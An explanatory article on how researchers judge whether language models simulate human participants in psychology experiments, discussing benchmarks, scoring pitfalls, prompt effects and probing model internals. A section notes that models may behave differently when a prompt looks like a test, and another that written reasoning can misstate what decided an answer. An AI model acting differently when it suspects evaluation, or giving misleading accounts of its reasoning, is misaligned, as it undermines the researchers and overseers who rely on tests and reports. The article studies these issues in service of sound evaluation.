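Larger models matched people better, but over two years models improved much more slowly at this than on tests of mathematics, science and programming. Gemini 3.1 Pro was weakest at physical reasoning. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers can train models more easily in subjects where a computer can check the answer.

Errors in converting the experiments might also have lowered the scores. To check, the researchers repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new people. Their answers matched the original ones with an average R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So in those experiments, most of the gap between the model's answers and the original ones reflects a real difference between the model and people rather than conversion errors.

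Better reasoning does not seem to explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers differed from people's, at least on the only 11 experiments that had a published measure of accuracy. On those, the model was right 73% of the time and people 79%, which is not a significant difference. The model matched people's answers best on the experiments where its accuracy was highest relative to theirs. Newer models may be more accurate than people on more of the experiments, and could then have a low R² despite performing very well.

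R² also misses some differences between a model's ratings and people's. If people rate three events at 20, 50 and 80, a model that rates them at 40, 50 and 60 gets a perfect score, even though its ratings are much less extreme. So does a model that rates them at 80, 50 and 20, because squaring the correlation removes the minus sign. Wu and colleagues therefore also measured how far each model's whole spread of answers was from people's. By this measure, the best models were again further from people than people were from one another.

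### Whether a model shows the same effects

HumanStudy-Bench scores the conclusion of an experiment instead of the individual answers. Liu and colleagues had ten models play the participants in the 12 classic studies, with as many simulated participants as the originals had. They then ran the original statistical tests on the models' answers. Let h be the probability, given the human data, that people show an effect, and m the same probability for the model. The basic score for agreement is

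h × m + (1 − h) × (1 − m)

If h is 0.99 and m is 0.13, the score is 0.14, because people almost certainly show the effect and the model probably doesn't. The full version also gives a low score when the model shows the opposite effect.

In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), Liu, Shang and colleagues applied this approach to 45 hypotheses from the same 12 studies. Later research with people had supported all 45 hypotheses. The best combination of model and instructions scored 0.59, which means it would be expected to reach the human conclusion on about 59% of tests. Where people showed an effect in one direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite effect. Even when the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the size of the human ones.

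For example, students in one of the original studies believed that their peers were more comfortable with campus drinking than they were, by an average of 1.71 points. The typical gap among simulated students was 0.63. A researcher who used the models to plan a study would have expected a much weaker effect and might have recruited far more people than necessary.

The two reports share their studies and models, so they are not independent evidence. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, mixing the answers of all ten models matched people's answers less well than a typical single model did, but in the other report a mixture did at least as well as most single models. The reports average the scores of individual tests differently, which may explain this conflict. The conflict is a reason to be cautious about small differences in either report. The large gap between models and people appears in both, although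 most of the ten models were small or inexpensive, and stronger ones might do better.

### One contrast can matter more than the average

A high average score can hide a failure on the only part of an experiment that separates two theories. Suppose a model watches 20 clips of colliding billiard balls and judges whether ball A caused ball B to go through a gate. In 18 clips, judging by contact gives the same answer as judging by what would have happened without A, and people rate nine of these clips 90 and nine 10. The other two clips are identical except that one has a brick that would have stopped B without A. People rate the clip with the brick 90 and the other 10.

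Now suppose the model uses only contact. Its ratings match people's on the first 18 clips, but it gives both of the last two a rating of 90. Its R² is 0.82, well above the best score in CogGym, although it ignores the brick. A model that took account of the brick but gave noisier ratings everywhere could easily get a lower overall score, even though it works more like people.

For this reason, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that researchers should judge models on the conditions that separate rival theories. They also recommend comparing several models, including simple statistical ones, and versions of the same model with a feature removed. One model that behaves like people shows only that such a model is possible. If removing a feature makes the likeness disappear, that feature matters, at least in that model.

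Shah and colleagues suggest that matching people across many related experiments also strengthens the case, and cite Centaur as an example. Breadth makes a lucky match less likely, but it does little to rule out a shortcut that works nearly everywhere, such as expecting people to repeat their last choice. Like the thousand purchases in the unaltered shop, a hundred and sixty experiments in which that shortcut succeeds can't show whether a model is using it. A few experiments in which repeating a choice and learning from rewards lead to different behaviour would show more, as the controversial sentences did for earlier language models.

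Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their summary scores don't use such contrasts, even though many CogGym experiments contain them. Since the platform already has the human data, researchers could rescore the models on the critical conditions alone.

### When the wording decides the result

Comparing a model with people also requires an auxiliary assumption, which Shah and colleagues call a linking hypothesis, about which of the model's outputs corresponds to a human answer. For example, to test whether a model can detect that a sentence is ungrammatical, researchers could ask it directly, or they could compare the probabilities it assigns to the sentence and to a grammatical version of it.

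Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to sentences can give a different result from asking it whether they are acceptable. Suppose a model assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability in 90 of 100 pairs but outputs "yes" every time it is asked whether a sentence is acceptable. It would score 90% by the first method and 50% by the second, and the lower score would reflect its bias towards "yes" rather than a lack of grammatical knowledge. Shah and colleagues warn that such biases can also make a model seem more humanlike than it is, and recommend checking whether several methods agree.

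Translating a task into text can change what it tests. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test, people have to find the rule behind a grid of shapes. Researchers have converted the shapes into digits so that language models could take the test. The rules stay the same, but a person looking at the shapes has to notice that size or colour matters, whereas the digits already list those properties. A model that scores as well on the digits as people do on the shapes has therefore done a somewhat different task. Giving people the digits too would make the comparison fairer.

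Models' low scores on video in CogGym could mean that they reason differently from people about moving objects, or that they can't see clearly where the objects are. To separate these explanations, researchers could give both people and models an exact written description of each scene. If the models then matched people much better, poor vision would explain much of the original gap.

The description of the person a model is told to imitate also affects the result. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, paraphrasing the instructions changed the agreement score by up to 8.8 percentage points, while changing the description of the participant could change it by more than 32. Longer descriptions were not reliably better. In the report on the 45 hypotheses, adding details such as age and occupation raised the average score by 3.4 points, but also adding a life story made almost no difference, improving agreement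 on 15 hypotheses and reducing it on 11. A researcher who tries many descriptions and reports the best one has fitted the model to the human results, and should test that description on studies not used to choose it.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. This is a particular risk in psychological experiments, because a page of instructions about lotteries or slot machines looks more like a test than most ordinary requests do.

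Researchers could analyse only the runs in which the model doesn't mention a test. But if it mentioned one in, say, 96% of 500 runs, only 20 would be left, and they might not be typical. A model could also suspect a test without mentioning it.

Human participants also know they are in an experiment, but they often don't know what it is about, which helps protect the results. In the hedge maze, for example, nearly everyone missed the wormholes. Matched conditions give experiments on models some of the same protection. If two versions of a task look equally like a test and differ only in where a brick stands, any general effect of looking like a test should be the same for both, so it can't easily explain a difference in the model's responses. This protection fails if the model can identify the particular contrast and predict what result the experimenter expects, which is more likely with a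 famous experiment than a new one.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a language model's parameters can examine it far more thoroughly than a brain. They can record all its internal activity, switch off one component and run exactly the same trial again. This is very useful when two explanations of the model predict the same behaviour.

Binz and colleagues used Centaur's internal activity to predict brain scans of 94 people doing a two-stage decision task. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did, and much better than a conventional theory of the task. The comparison with Llama is more informative because a language model has far more internal numbers to fit to the scans than a conventional theory does. For scans of five other people reading sentences, Centaur's advantage over Llama averaged only 0.007 in the correlation. Even a large advantage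 would show only that the model's activity contains information related to brain activity, not that the model and the brain use that information in the same way.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some researchers compare the length of this text with how long people take to answer. Shah and colleagues caution that the written reasoning can misrepresent what determined the answer. The answer may be fixed before the model starts to write, or the text may leave out the real reason for it.

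Changing a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence of how it works than observing that activity. To test whether Centaur relies on the order of people's choices, researchers could block information about earlier choices from reaching its prediction while leaving the text intact. If Centaur then predicted poorly, but blocking an equal amount of other information did little harm, that would support the explanation that it uses choice order as a shortcut. The intervention might also disturb other processes, since the parts of a language model rarely correspond neatly to processes such as memory or habit.

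Such an experiment would explain how Centaur predicts people's choices, but not how people make them. Its result would still give researchers a hypothesis to test. If Centaur relied on how long a person had stayed with one machine, researchers could give new participants games in which long stays and recent rewards favour different choices, and see which choices they make.
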